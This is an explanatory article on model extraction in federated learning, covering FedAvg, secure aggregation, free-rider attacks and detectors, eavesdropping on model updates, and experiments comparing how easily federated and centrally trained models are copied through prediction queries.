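# Model extraction from federated learning: why distributed training does not protect a model's intellectual property

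## How federated learning shares a model, and who can copy it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate parties. Each party trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) while working at Google. They intended it for phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that make good training material but are often too private or too bulky to gather in a data centre. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues reported in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that Google was using the method in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in its "Hey Siri" voice trigger, and that developers had proposed it for fraud detection, drug discovery and medical imaging.

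In federated learning, a server coordinates parties called clients as they train a shared global model. Raw data never leaves a client, but the global model travels between the server and the clients in every round. This matters to anyone who regards the model as property, because a client could keep the copy it receives. A customer who took no part in the training could also build a similar model from the global model's outputs.

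### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks some of the eligible clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's predictions. Each client trains the model on its own data for one or more passes and uploads the resulting weights. The server combines the uploads into new weights for the next round.

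The standard rule for combining them is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, from the 2016 paper. If client k holds nₖ training examples out of n in total and finishes the round with weights wₖ, the new global weights are

w′ = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

with the sum running over the clients in the round. Suppose hospital A has 300 patient records, hospital B has 100, and we follow a single weight. The server sends both hospitals the value 0.40. Training moves A's value to 0.60 and B's to 0.20. A holds three quarters of the records, so the server computes 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50 and sends 0.50 to both hospitals for the next round. Neither hospital has shown the other a record, and both now hold the new weight. The same sum runs for every weight in the network. One of the networks in the 2016 experiments, a small one for reading handwritten digits, has 1,663,370 of them.

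Averaging of this kind works only if the clients start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-reading networks, each on a different set of 600 images, and averaged the weights of each pair. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. The server therefore has to send the current model, in some form, to every selected client before that client can contribute. When training ends, each client usually receives a copy of the finished model as well, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025).

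### Phones, institutions and divided models

How much of the model a client sees depends on the kind of federation. Avent and colleagues distinguish "cross-device" federations, made up of phones and other personal devices, from "cross-silo" federations of organisations. A cross-device federation can draw on a million to ten billion devices. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and any one phone will probably take part only once. Someone who copies the weights from a phone during training therefore gets the model from a single round, quite possibly an early one when the model is still poor. The finished model may still reach that phone later, when the company installs it for everyday use.

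An institutional federation typically has between 2 and 100 clients, which are almost always online and can join every round. A member sees every version of the model, including the last. The members may also be rivals. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of banks that build a credit-scoring model together without revealing their customers' finances to competitors.

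In both of these arrangements, every client normally trains the whole model, because every client holds the same kinds of facts about different people. This is horizontal federated learning. Vertical federated learning suits parties that hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank with financial records and a hospital with medical ones. Each party trains the part of the model that processes that party's columns of data. The parties exchange intermediate results, which help the others calculate their own adjustments, but not normally full sets of weights.

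A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. In split federated learning, the clients hold the first layers and the server holds the rest. A client runs its data through its own layers and sends the output of the last one, called the "cut layer", to the server. The server finishes the calculation and returns the gradients at the cut, which the client uses to adjust its layers. The client never receives the server's layers, but an attacker may try to reconstruct them from the outputs and gradients exchanged.

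### What the privacy tools hide

A client's update can reveal its training data even though the raw data never leaves the client. McMahan and colleagues noted that if a text model has one input for each word, the non-zero entries in a client's gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Later attacks reconstructed training examples from gradients. The two usual defenses are secure aggregation and differential privacy.

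Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. A common construction uses random masks that cancel. In the hospital example, A's weighted contribution is 0.45 and B's is 0.05. The hospitals agree in secret on a random number, say 3.10. A adds it and sends 3.55; B subtracts it and sends −3.05. The server adds the two messages and gets 0.50, the correct average, while each message alone tells it nothing useful. (With only two clients the hospitals remain exposed to each other, because A can subtract its own 0.45 from the total. Larger groups make that harder.)

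Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about one person from the trained model. In the usual federated version, the server caps the size of each client's update, adds the updates together and then adds random noise. This guarantees that including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which often makes the model less accurate.

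Neither tool hides the global model from those who receive it. The masks cancel by design, so the server sends out an ordinary working model. Differential privacy alters the model, but everyone gets the same altered version. If noise changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.51, the owner uses 0.51 and so does a client that keeps the weights. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists both tools as defences against model extraction and credits them with protecting the global model as well as the clients' updates. It is hard to see how either tool protects the model from a client that simply saves the file. In *WAFFLE*, Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020) assume a secure aggregator throughout, and they write that every client can still obtain the complete global model in each round, by reverse-engineering the training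 software if necessary. Hiding the weights from a client requires other methods, such as training on encrypted weights or inside protected hardware.

### Copying a model from its answers

Most research on copying models is about attackers who never see the weights. In machine-learning-as-a-service (MLaaS), a company keeps its model on its own computers and sells predictions through a prediction API, an online interface that takes an input and returns the model's prediction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang et al., 2016) showed that these predictions can be enough to copy the model. For example, a logistic regression is a simple model with one weight per input feature and one constant, so with d features it has d + 1 unknowns. Each prediction that includes an exact confidence value gives the attacker one equation, so d + 1 random queries are normally enough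 to solve for the unknowns.

Larger models require a less direct method. The attacker collects inputs, sends them to the API, records the answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. In this process, called model extraction, the original is the victim model and the copy is the extracted model. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can afford or the provider allows. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (Ahamed, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested budgets between 5,000 and 25,000 queries against a federated model. At Google's 2016 minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, 25,000 queries would have cost $12.50.

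Researchers judge the copy by two measures, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set apart:

- accuracy = test inputs that the extracted model labels correctly ÷ all test inputs
- fidelity = test inputs on which the extracted model and the victim model give the same label ÷ all test inputs

Accuracy measures how often the copy's predictions match the true labels, while fidelity measures how often they match the victim model's predictions, mistakes included. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) also explains this distinction.

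A victim model labels 80 of 100 test images correctly. The extracted model gives the same label on 77 of those 80 and gets the other 3 wrong. On the 20 images the victim mislabels, the extracted model gives the same wrong label 18 times, the correct label once and a different wrong label once. The two models agree on 77 + 18 = 95 images, so fidelity is 95%. The extracted model is correct on 77 + 1 = 78 images, so its accuracy is 78%. A different copy could correct many of the victim's mistakes and reach 85% accuracy with only 80% fidelity. Fidelity still limits how far a copy's accuracy can differ from the victim's. A copy that disagrees with this victim on 5 of the 100 images must have an accuracy between 75% and 85%, because each disagreement can gain or lose at most one correct answer.

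Which measure matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants free predictions cares about accuracy and would rather not copy the victim's errors. One who wants to find inputs that fool the victim needs fidelity, because inputs that fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the original.

Jagielski and colleagues also describe a stricter goal, functional equivalence, in which the two models agree on every possible input. Even that would not reveal the exact weights of a typical neural network. Doubling everything that enters one artificial neuron and halving what leaves it changes the weights but gives the same answers. An attacker who sees only answers cannot tell the two versions apart, but a client in an ordinary federation receives the actual weights from the server.

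### Four attackers

"Attacker" therefore covers people in very different positions, and the table lists the four that matter here. The watermark in the first row is a testable mark that an owner deliberately places in a model to recognise copies.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it lacks | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client that receives all the weights | The complete global model in each round it joins, and usually the finished one; the training settings | The other clients' data; often enough data of its own to train an equally good model | To use, sell or pass on the model outside the agreed terms, with any watermark removed |
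| Client that holds part of the model | Its own layers, or the part that reads its own data; the intermediate values and gradients it exchanges | The parts that the server or other clients hold | A complete model that works without the other parties |
| Outsider with a prediction API | Answers to its queries, as bare labels or with confidence values | The weights, the training data and usually the architecture; unlimited queries | A substitute that saves the fees, or a stand-in on which to prepare attacks |
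| Eavesdropper on the network | The size, direction and timing of encrypted packets | The contents of the packets, and so the weights and gradients | The type of model, as groundwork for another attack |

The client with all the weights can copy the model most easily. *FedRight* (2023) assumes that such a client also knows the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), the learning rate and the averaging rule. It also considers a "downstream" party, which took no part in training but holds the finished weights. This party knows less about how the model was trained but can copy it just as easily. *FedCIP* (2023) describes attackers who join a federation posing as honest participants, leak the model repeatedly, and use further training or pruning (deleting unimportant connections) to destroy any watermark. The table's assumption that a client has little data comes from Tekgul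 and colleagues, who reason that a client with plenty of data would train its own model, but the assumption may not hold for a large hospital or bank.

The outsider in Ahamed and colleagues' threat model is a registered customer, so logins and access keys do not stop it. It has unlabelled inputs to send and does not know whether the model came from federated or central training.

An eavesdropper learns much less. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between a server and three kinds of client device at the wi-fi access point. They cut the recordings into windows of about four to five minutes and trained classifiers to recognise the model from the size and timing of the traffic, since bigger models require bigger updates and the timing varies with the model's design. The classifiers could tell convolutional networks, common for images, from recurrent networks,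 common for sequences. They reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 98% when all the model types were known, and up to 91% when unknown types could appear. The test assumed that each device trained one model at a time and kept a fixed network address, which made the traffic easier to sort. Even with a perfect score, the eavesdropper would learn only the family of the model and none of its weights, though this could help an outsider choose an architecture for a copy.

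### Who owns the model, and what a copy costs

Copying a model is theft only if someone owns it, and federated learning does not determine who the owner is. Tekgul and colleagues assume one model owner and many clients who own only their data. That assumption fits a phone keyboard, where a company designs the model, runs the server and decides what happens to the trained model.

The idea of model theft fits a consortium of hospitals or banks less well. The members supply the data and much of the computing, and Avent and colleagues observe that in many such cases only those who took part in the training receive the final model. A member that keeps its copy has then stolen nothing, because it joined to get the model. Disputes are more likely when a member sells the model, passes it to someone outside, or leaves and keeps using it. The company that runs the server may also be a hired coordinator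 with no claim to the model, in which case the members need to monitor its copy too.

A free-rider can receive the global model without contributing any training by sending fake updates that look genuine. Competitors in a consortium have reason to worry about this even when nobody leaks anything. Proposed remedies include paying contributors and giving weaker versions of the model to those who contribute less. Both require the consortium to agree on what a contribution is worth, and no technical arrangement settles who legally owns the model.

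Keeping the model secret is part of an MLaaS provider's business. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a provider may recover the cost of training by charging for predictions. A customer who extracts the model stops paying, and if extraction costs less than the fees it avoids, the provider may never recover that cost. Jagielski and colleagues add that design work and data collection often cost more than the final training run. A participant in federated learning can cause the same losses. *Privacy and Trust Redefined in Federated Machine Learning* (2021) describes a malicious client that copies the model it receives to avoid usage fees or to sell it to third parties.

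A copied model can cause harm beyond lost fees. A spam or fraud filter works partly because the people it screens do not know exactly what it blocks. A fraudster with a copy can privately test as many variations as they like and submit only one that passes. A copy may also help an attacker discover whether a particular person's record was in the training data, since such tests often work better when the attacker can inspect the model's internals. This risk is especially important to a federation that adopted federated learning to protect its clients' data.

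### Two claims about the model's safety

Federated learning can protect raw training data, but it leaves the model's weights more exposed, since each selected client is one more place from which someone can take them. McMahan and colleagues wrote that their method can reduce security risks by limiting the attack surface to the device alone, whereas central collection exposes both the device and the cloud. They were writing about raw data, so their claim does not extend to the weights.

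The other conclusion is that federated learning makes a model easier to steal than central training does. Ahamed and colleagues write that the "distributed nature makes it particularly susceptible" to extraction, and Zhao and colleagues' survey of distributed computing describes "unique vulnerabilities". That survey names two dangers in federated learning: a server may reconstruct clients' data or local models, and clients may infer other clients' data from the global model. Neither involves copying the global model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions electromagnetic and cache-timing attacks on edge and federated systems, but these exploit the hardware that runs a model and would work equally well on a centrally trained one. Tekgul and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that federated learning raises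 the risk of theft by clients because the model is on their devices.

How much federation adds to a model's exposure depends on how the company would otherwise have deployed it. If the company would have kept the weights on its own servers and sold only predictions, federation gives the weights to people who would never have had them. If it was going to install the finished model on every phone anyway, those weights would have been exposed even with central training, and federation mainly adds access to earlier versions. Testing whether federation changes the risk from an outsider who only sends queries requires training one model centrally and another by federation on the same data, then giving the attacker the same query budget against each.

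## What theory proves about obtaining the model

An outsider who queries a model sees only the finished model's answers. If central and federated training produced the same weights, the two models would answer every query identically, and an attack based on those answers would work equally well on both. Federated training can therefore affect such an attack only by producing a different model. Clients and eavesdroppers require a separate analysis because they see parts of the training.

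### Recovering a simple model exactly

As the previous section explained, d + 1 exact predictions are normally enough to recover a logistic regression with d features. The model's formula shows why:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here p is the probability that the model returns, w·x is the sum of the features times their weights, and b is the constant. Anyone who receives p can compute the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal w·x + b, so each answer gives a linear equation in w and b. Tramèr and colleagues point out that at least d + 1 queries are needed, and that d + 1 suffice if no query's equation follows from the others.

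Suppose several banks have trained a fraud model with two features and sell its predictions. An outsider sends three inputs:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.20 | −1.386 | b = −1.386 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | w₁ + b = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.10 | −2.197 | w₂ + b = −2.197 |

The solution is b = −1.386, w₁ = 1.386 and w₂ = −0.811. The outsider can now calculate the answer for (1, 1) without paying for it. The log-odds are −0.811, so the probability is 0.308, exactly what the banks' model would return. With the inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which lie on one line, the outsider could have found b and the sum w₁ + w₂ but not the two weights separately. Random inputs almost never lie on one line.

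The same result holds for federated learning, because averaging the weights of several logistic regressions gives another logistic regression. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data. If a thousand banks trained a model with two features on ten million records, an outsider would still need three queries to copy it. In their 2016 tests on public data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested, and each would have cost less than ten cents at Google's price at the time.

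The method needs precise probabilities. If the API returned only "fraud" or "not fraud", the outsider could locate the boundary where w·x + b = 0 and use it to reproduce the labels. They could not recover the probabilities, because doubling w and b changes the probabilities without moving the boundary.

This shortcut fails for a neural network with a hidden layer. The unknown weights of one layer pass through a non-linear function and are then multiplied by the unknown weights of the next, so taking log-odds no longer gives linear equations. Instead, the attacker starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to make the copy's answers match the victim's. For a logistic regression with more than two classes, a standard penalty on large weights gives this search a single minimum. With a hidden layer, the search may stop at a local minimum, where no small adjustment helps although the copy still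 differs from the original.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters. The copy matched the victim model on 94.3% of randomly generated inputs after 1,112 queries, and on 99.99% after 11,125. That is close enough for most purposes, but they had to find the number of queries by trial because no formula like d + 1 gave it in advance.

### Free-riders and the model they receive

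In an ordinary federation, the server sends each client the weights, so a client has no equations to solve to obtain the model. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021) proved in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* that, under certain assumptions, a client that contributes nothing does not spoil the model it hopes to receive.

The analysis divides the clients into honest ones, who train on their data, and free-riders, who have none. A free-rider still declares a number of training examples, and the server, which cannot check this number, weights the upload by it. The analysis treats each model parameter separately and assumes that each honest client's loss is roughly a parabola with its minimum at the value that best fits that client's data. Under this assumption, a round of local training moves the parameter a fixed fraction of the way to that value and adds Gaussian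 noise, because training picks its examples at random.

In "plain" free-riding, the free-rider sends back the weights it has just received. Write θᵗ for the global weight after t rounds with honest clients only, and θ̃ᵗ for the same weight when free-riders take part. Theorem 2 states that if training with the honest clients converges in expectation, then

E[θ̃ᵗ − θᵗ] → 0 as t → ∞

so that on average the free-riders end up with the model that the honest clients would have trained without them.

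An example with a single parameter shows why. Its best value is 1.00 for every honest client, training starts from 0.00, and there is no noise. When every client is honest, training halves the error each round. Now a free-rider joins before the first round and declares enough examples to get 20% of the weight in the server's average. In the first round, the honest clients upload 0.50 and the free-rider returns the 0.00 it received, so the server computes 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.00 = 0.40. The error falls from 1.00 to 0.60 instead of 0.50. In the second round, the honest clients move from 0.40 to 0.70, the free-rider returns 0.40, and the average is 0.64, which leaves an error of 0.36. The error shrinks by a factor of 0.6 every round and still goes to zero.

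| Free-riders' share of the weight | Error left after each round | Rounds until the error is below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 0.50 | 10 |
| 20% | × 0.60 | 14 |
| 50% | × 0.75 | 25 |
| 90% | × 0.95 | 135 |

The free-rider slows training but does not change the final weight. Once the honest clients' average equals the weight they received, the free-rider's copy equals it too, so averaging leaves the weight unchanged. The federation would learn nothing only if every client were a free-rider.

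The theorem concerns the average over many possible training runs. A single run still ends with a model slightly different from the one the honest clients would train alone, as two honest runs would also differ, and the expected variation grows without limit as the free-riders declare more and more data relative to what the honest clients have. Because the theorem compares the result only with a model trained by the honest clients, it does not count what the others lose when a bank withholds valuable records.

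A server can catch a plain free-rider by checking whether the weights it sent came back unchanged. Fraboni and colleagues therefore also analyse free-riders who add random noise that resembles the noise of real training. The average result is the same, but the scatter increases with the amount of noise and with the free-rider's share of the total aggregation weight. If the honest clients' noise fades as training settles and the free-rider makes its own noise fade too, the scatter disappears. Similar results hold for FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that discourages clients from moving far from the global model.

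In the 2021 experiments, five honest clients trained small models on handwritten digits, photographs or the text of Shakespeare's plays. One, five or 45 free-riders joined them, making up about 15%, 50% or 90% of the clients. The free-riders had no data, so they based their noise level on how much the global model had changed between the first two rounds. On the Shakespeare task, the final accuracy in all three cases fell within the range of 30 runs with honest clients only. With 50% free-riders, training was slightly slower. With 90%, the loss was still well above its minimum at the end of the planned rounds, as the theory predicts. Accuracy still looked normal because honest training reaches its full accuracy early on this task, so final accuracy understates the damage.

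### Catching free-riders

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) was the first study of the problem. It proposes a detector that compresses each client's update into a short summary, adds the spread of the update's values and flags clients that look unusual. It also introduces the delta-weights attack, a disguise that later detectors have had to handle. The free-rider submits the difference between the last two global models as its own update. This difference is roughly the average change that all clients made one round earlier, so it closely resembles an honest update.

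The server can also check how a client arrived at its weights. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, reported that earlier defences could degrade sharply once more than 20% of clients were free-riders. In their method, each client counts how often each weight in the second-to-last layer changes by more than the average amount during local training, and uploads the counts with its update. A free-rider that has not trained must invent these counts. The server sorts the clients into two groups, averages each separately and sends each group only its own average, so suspected free-riders stop receiving the honest clients' work.

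*FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) uses privacy attacks to test whether clients really trained the model. In some tests, the server gives every client 100 extra examples to train on and then looks for traces of them in the updates. In others, it estimates the mix of labels in each client's data and flags estimates that seem to come from noise or from the global model. With ten free-riders among 100 clients and similar data across clients, the best test had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 against Fraboni and colleagues' disguise and 0.94 against an attack based on Lin and colleagues'.

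The tests did worse when the clients' data differed greatly, because honest updates then look unusual too. A third disguise also imitates the size of honest updates. Against it, the four tests scored between 0.84 and 0.94 when one of eight clients was a free-rider and the clients had similar data, but between 0.20 and 0.66 when the data was very uneven. Differential privacy reduced the scores of the tests based on extra examples to 0.25 or less. The label-mix tests still scored 0.98 against Fraboni and colleagues' disguise, but only 0.60 and 0.30 against the one based on Lin and colleagues' attack.

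These detectors can also miss clients that start honestly and stop training later. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) let all clients train for two rounds before some began to free-ride. Chen and colleagues' detector adds up its counts over the rounds, so the honest start hid the later free-riding. On handwritten digits, its F1 score against the delta-weights attack was about 0.2. Nakamura's method judges each round separately. The server keeps the earlier global models, calculates the pattern that a client copying them would submit, and looks for clients that match. With one free-rider among ten clients, the method's mean F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of data set, data distribution and attack, and 0.861 in the other.

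This is a large improvement, although it assumes that free-riders are a minority and that the server sees every client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Even when nobody was cheating, the method flagged honest clients 8.8% of the time on one data set and 9.7% on another. In a federation of ten, that is nearly one client wrongly flagged per round. These errors do little harm if the server merely leaves a flagged update out of the average, as Nakamura's does, but would do serious harm if it expelled clients for being flagged.

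Some free-riders send real updates but train on very little data. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) simulates a free-rider that duplicates a very small amount of data until its data set looks as large as the others', so counting examples would not expose it. When one client in five was free-riding, scores calculated from the clients' gradients usually exposed the free-rider. The scores were less reliable early in training, when they also made some honest clients look suspicious.

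Even a perfect detector of free-riding would do little to protect the model. Under Nakamura's method, flagged clients still download the same global model as the others. Chen and colleagues' server withholds the honest clients' work, but a client that cheats only after several honest rounds already has the models from those rounds. A client that trains faithfully to the end can also save the finished model, and no test for free-riding will flag it.

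### Keeping a better model than the shared one

A client in a consortium of rivals may want a better model than the others have. Zhang and Ye (2025) tested a way for colluding clients to get one in *FedThief*, using experiments rather than a proof. The colluders train private models on real data and share the gradients only among themselves. Each also trains a decoy model and sends the server distorted updates from it, which makes the shared model worse.

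The decoy then applies the returned global update, so it also incorporates what the honest clients contributed. A third model applies only the distorted updates, to track the damage they do. The colluders weight the three models using a small logistic regression fitted on data held back from training. The combined predictions guide the next round of private training.

Zhang and Ye used 50 clients with similar data. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 40% of the clients colluded and the server used ordinary FedAvg. The colluders' own model reached 55.99% accuracy, about 17 points above the shared model's 38.84% but about 5 points below the 61.28% that the same federation reached without an attack. Such an attack makes sense only for clients who care more about being ahead of their rivals than about having a good model.

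The advantage was much smaller with fewer colluders or an easier task. When 20% of the clients colluded, the gap in the same test was 2.65 points. On handwritten digits under FedAvg, it was below half a point even when 40% colluded. Aggregation rules designed to resist bad updates did not reliably help. Under one of them, Bulyan, a different distortion pushed the shared model down to 16.23% while the colluders kept 51.61%.

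It is less clear how much of the colluders' accuracy came from the honest clients. Zhang and Ye use a client training alone as their lower limit. But twenty colluding clients with 40% of the data could also train together without the federation, and would presumably do better than one client alone, so comparing them with a lone client can overstate what they gained from the honest clients.

### Listening to the uploads

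The eavesdropper described earlier saw only the size and timing of encrypted packets. Maity and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, consider a more powerful one that can read what a client sends to the server. They measure the client's protection as the expected squared distance between its true parameters and the eavesdropper's estimate of them:

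protection = E‖x_client − x_eavesdropper‖²

A value of zero means the eavesdropper has the exact parameters. The analysis covers the limit of this quantity after many rounds, both for algorithms that upload whole models and for those that upload only the difference between the model the client received and the one it trained.

Uploading whole models, as FedAvg does in its original form, gives no protection against an eavesdropper with any chance of reading a given message. The eavesdropper will eventually read a message sent late in training, which contains a model close to the final one. This result holds whether the eavesdropper catches nearly every message or one in a thousand, although the interception rate would matter in a short training run.

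Uploading differences leaves some protection even if an eavesdropper reads every message the client sends. In the two-hospital example, hospital A received 0.40 and trained to 0.60, so it would upload +0.20. The server then sent back 0.50. If A now trains to 0.55, it uploads +0.05. An eavesdropper who assumes a starting value of zero and adds up the differences gets 0.25, which is 0.30 too low, so the squared distance is 0.09. The error results from the unknown starting value of 0.40 and the server's reply, which the eavesdropper did not see and which moved A's weight from 0.60 to 0.50.

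Maity and Chakrabarti's formula for an eavesdropper that hears every upload contains the same two parts. Let p be the chance that the server selects the client in a given round, e₀ the eavesdropper's initial error, and r_k its error in round k about the gap between the server's model and the client's last one. The protection is then the limit of

p(1 − p) Σ‖r_k‖² + ‖e₀ + p Σ r_k‖²

as the number of rounds grows. In the example, p is 1, e₀ is 0.40 and the r_k add up to −0.10, which gives 0.30² = 0.09 again. The client's own updates do not appear in the formula, because the eavesdropper has heard them all. Nor does the formula set a minimum. An eavesdropper who knows the starting model and can work out the server's changes reduces the protection to zero.

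The result depends on which messages the eavesdropper can read, and the analysis covers only an eavesdropper who reads one client's uploads. The server's messages to a client normally contain the whole global model, so reading a single one late in training is enough to obtain the model. An eavesdropper who reads every client's uploads can average them and lacks only the starting model.

It also leaves out ordinary transport encryption, which would stop someone on the network from reading these messages. Maity and Chakrabarti dismiss more elaborate cryptography, such as computing on encrypted data, as too demanding for phones, but that objection hardly applies to encrypting a connection. Their result matters mainly for federations whose links are unencrypted or whose encryption has failed. An attacker who broke into the server instead could read the global model directly.

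The distance between a copy's parameters and the original's is also an imperfect measure of how useful the copy is. Different weights can give the same answers, so a perfect copy can be far from the original. A small error in a few sensitive weights can also ruin a copy that is otherwise close.

Maity and Chakrabarti tested the estimated models, which partly answers this objection. Eight clients trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 for 30 rounds. The client's model classified 55–63% of test images correctly. An eavesdropper who read half of the uploaded differences and started from zero got a model with about 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Reading every upload raised accuracy only to about 13%, but starting from the client's first trained model raised it to 20–30%. This eavesdropper set the server's changes to zero instead of estimating them, so a more capable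 one might do better.

They also compared uploading differences with using FedAvg plus differential privacy, and concluded that uploading differences protects the model better. They tested the eavesdropper's model on client training images reconstructed from the intercepted messages. It classified less than 1% correctly when the client uploaded differences and 13–38% when the client uploaded whole models with noise. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different sets of reconstructed images. The theory gives a better reason for the same conclusion, which is that a whole model uploaded with noise is still usable.

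### What the proofs establish for large networks

These proofs refute the general claim that federated training protects a model from copying, because they show that an outsider can exactly recover a jointly trained logistic regression. They do not establish how difficult it is to copy a large network.

Counting equations gives a rough estimate of the queries needed for exact recovery. Recasens and colleagues used a version of AlexNet, an image network, with 62 million parameters. With ten classes, each answer contains nine independent probabilities, since the tenth follows from the rest. Determining every parameter would therefore take roughly 62 million ÷ 9, or 6.9 million queries. At Google's 2016 minimum price, these would have cost about $3,400, so the fees alone would not stop a determined competitor. The difficult part is solving the equations, because a search over 62 million parameters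 can reach many wrong solutions. But an attacker rarely needs every parameter. A copy that gives similar answers on the inputs people actually use may take far fewer queries, and the equation count does not set a minimum for such a copy.

The assumptions behind Fraboni and colleagues' theorem also fit a large network less well. The parabola is a reasonable approximation close to one minimum, but a large network has many minima, and a free-rider who changes the early rounds could lead training towards a different one. The final weights might then be far from those the honest clients would have reached alone. This would probably not matter to the free-rider if the other model worked equally well, but whether it would needs to be tested by experiment.

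A model's large size can remove some of its protection against eavesdropping. Nakamura notes the growing use of federated learning to fine-tune large language models, that is, to train existing models further for a particular purpose. If the existing model is public, the eavesdropper knows the starting weights, and e₀ in Maity and Chakrabarti's formula is zero. The eavesdropper then lacks only the server's changes to the weights, which are often very small in fine-tuning. Its estimate could therefore be a working language model from the first round, even if it never intercepts an upload.

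## Experiments in which an outsider queries the finished model

In 2025, Ahamed and colleagues tested whether a federated model is easier or harder for an outsider to copy than a centrally trained one. They trained some victim models centrally and others by federation, then ran the same extraction attack on all of them.

Earlier arguments about extracting federated models through queries had little direct evidence. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2022) warn in *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses* that customers can extract a federation's finished model through its API, but the attacks they cite copied centrally trained models.

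### How the attack worked

Ahamed and colleagues used three public sets of small images: CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes), MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). They set aside the standard test images and split the training images in half, using one half to train the victim model and the other to supply the attacker's queries. For CIFAR-10, each half has 25,000 images.

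The researchers trained each victim model in three ways: on one machine, across five clients and across ten. The federated versions ran on NVIDIA FLARE, a federated learning toolkit, and used FedAvg to combine the clients' weights. For each setup, they built a basic convolutional network (CNN) and a ResNet, a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers.

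The attacker sent the victim 5,000 to 25,000 unlabelled images from the query half and trained a new network centrally on the victim's predictions. Ahamed and colleagues then measured the new network's accuracy and fidelity on the test images.

In some runs, the new network started from random weights. In others, it was a ResNet already trained to classify other images, an approach called transfer learning. A pre-trained network already responds to edges, textures and shapes, so it needs fewer examples to learn new classes.

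The table gives the results for ResNet victims on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| | Central victim | 5-client victim | 10-client victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's accuracy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Copy from scratch, 5,000 queries: accuracy | 52.4 | 52.6 | 52.1 |
| Copy from scratch, 25,000 queries: accuracy | 68.4 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| Copy from scratch, 25,000 queries: fidelity | 66.9 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| Pre-trained copy, 5,000 queries: accuracy | 63.8 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
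| Pre-trained copy, 25,000 queries: accuracy | 75.8 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| Pre-trained copy, 25,000 queries: fidelity | 70.9 | 74.7 | 74.2 |

### Federated and central victims compared

Federation neither hindered nor clearly helped the attacker. With 25,000 queries, the copies made from scratch were almost equally accurate whether the victim had trained centrally (68.4%), across five clients (68.1%) or across ten (68.9%). These differences are about as large as the sampling error on each figure, given 10,000 test images, and Ahamed and colleagues report no repeated runs.

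This counts against two general claims about federated models, that distributed training protects a model from its customers and that it makes the model easier to steal. The copies of the federated victims should have been worse if the first claim were true and better if the second were.

A few results differ, but not in a consistent direction. When the attacker copied the CNN with 5,000 queries, the copy's accuracy was 60.0% for the central victim, 56.5% for the five-client victim and 53.1% for the ten-client victim. With 10,000 queries, all three copies scored between 63.5% and 63.8%. On FashionMNIST, copying the ResNet with 5,000 queries gave 83.6% accuracy for the central victim and 86.0% for the ten-client victim.

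The comparison is imperfect because the federated ResNets were 5 to 6 points more accurate than the central one, although all three were trained on the same images. Ahamed and colleagues do not report how many rounds of training each received, so the central model may have trained for less time. Because of this difference in accuracy, the copy trained from scratch fell further short of the ten-client victim (13.5 points) than of the central one (7.9 points).

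The wider gap seems more likely to reflect a limit on the copy than protection from federation. A ResNet trained from scratch on these 25,000 images probably reaches about 68% whichever of the three victims labels them. The CNN results do not suggest that federation protects the model either, since the copies fell short by 6.5 points for the central victim, 8.1 for five clients and 3.5 for ten.

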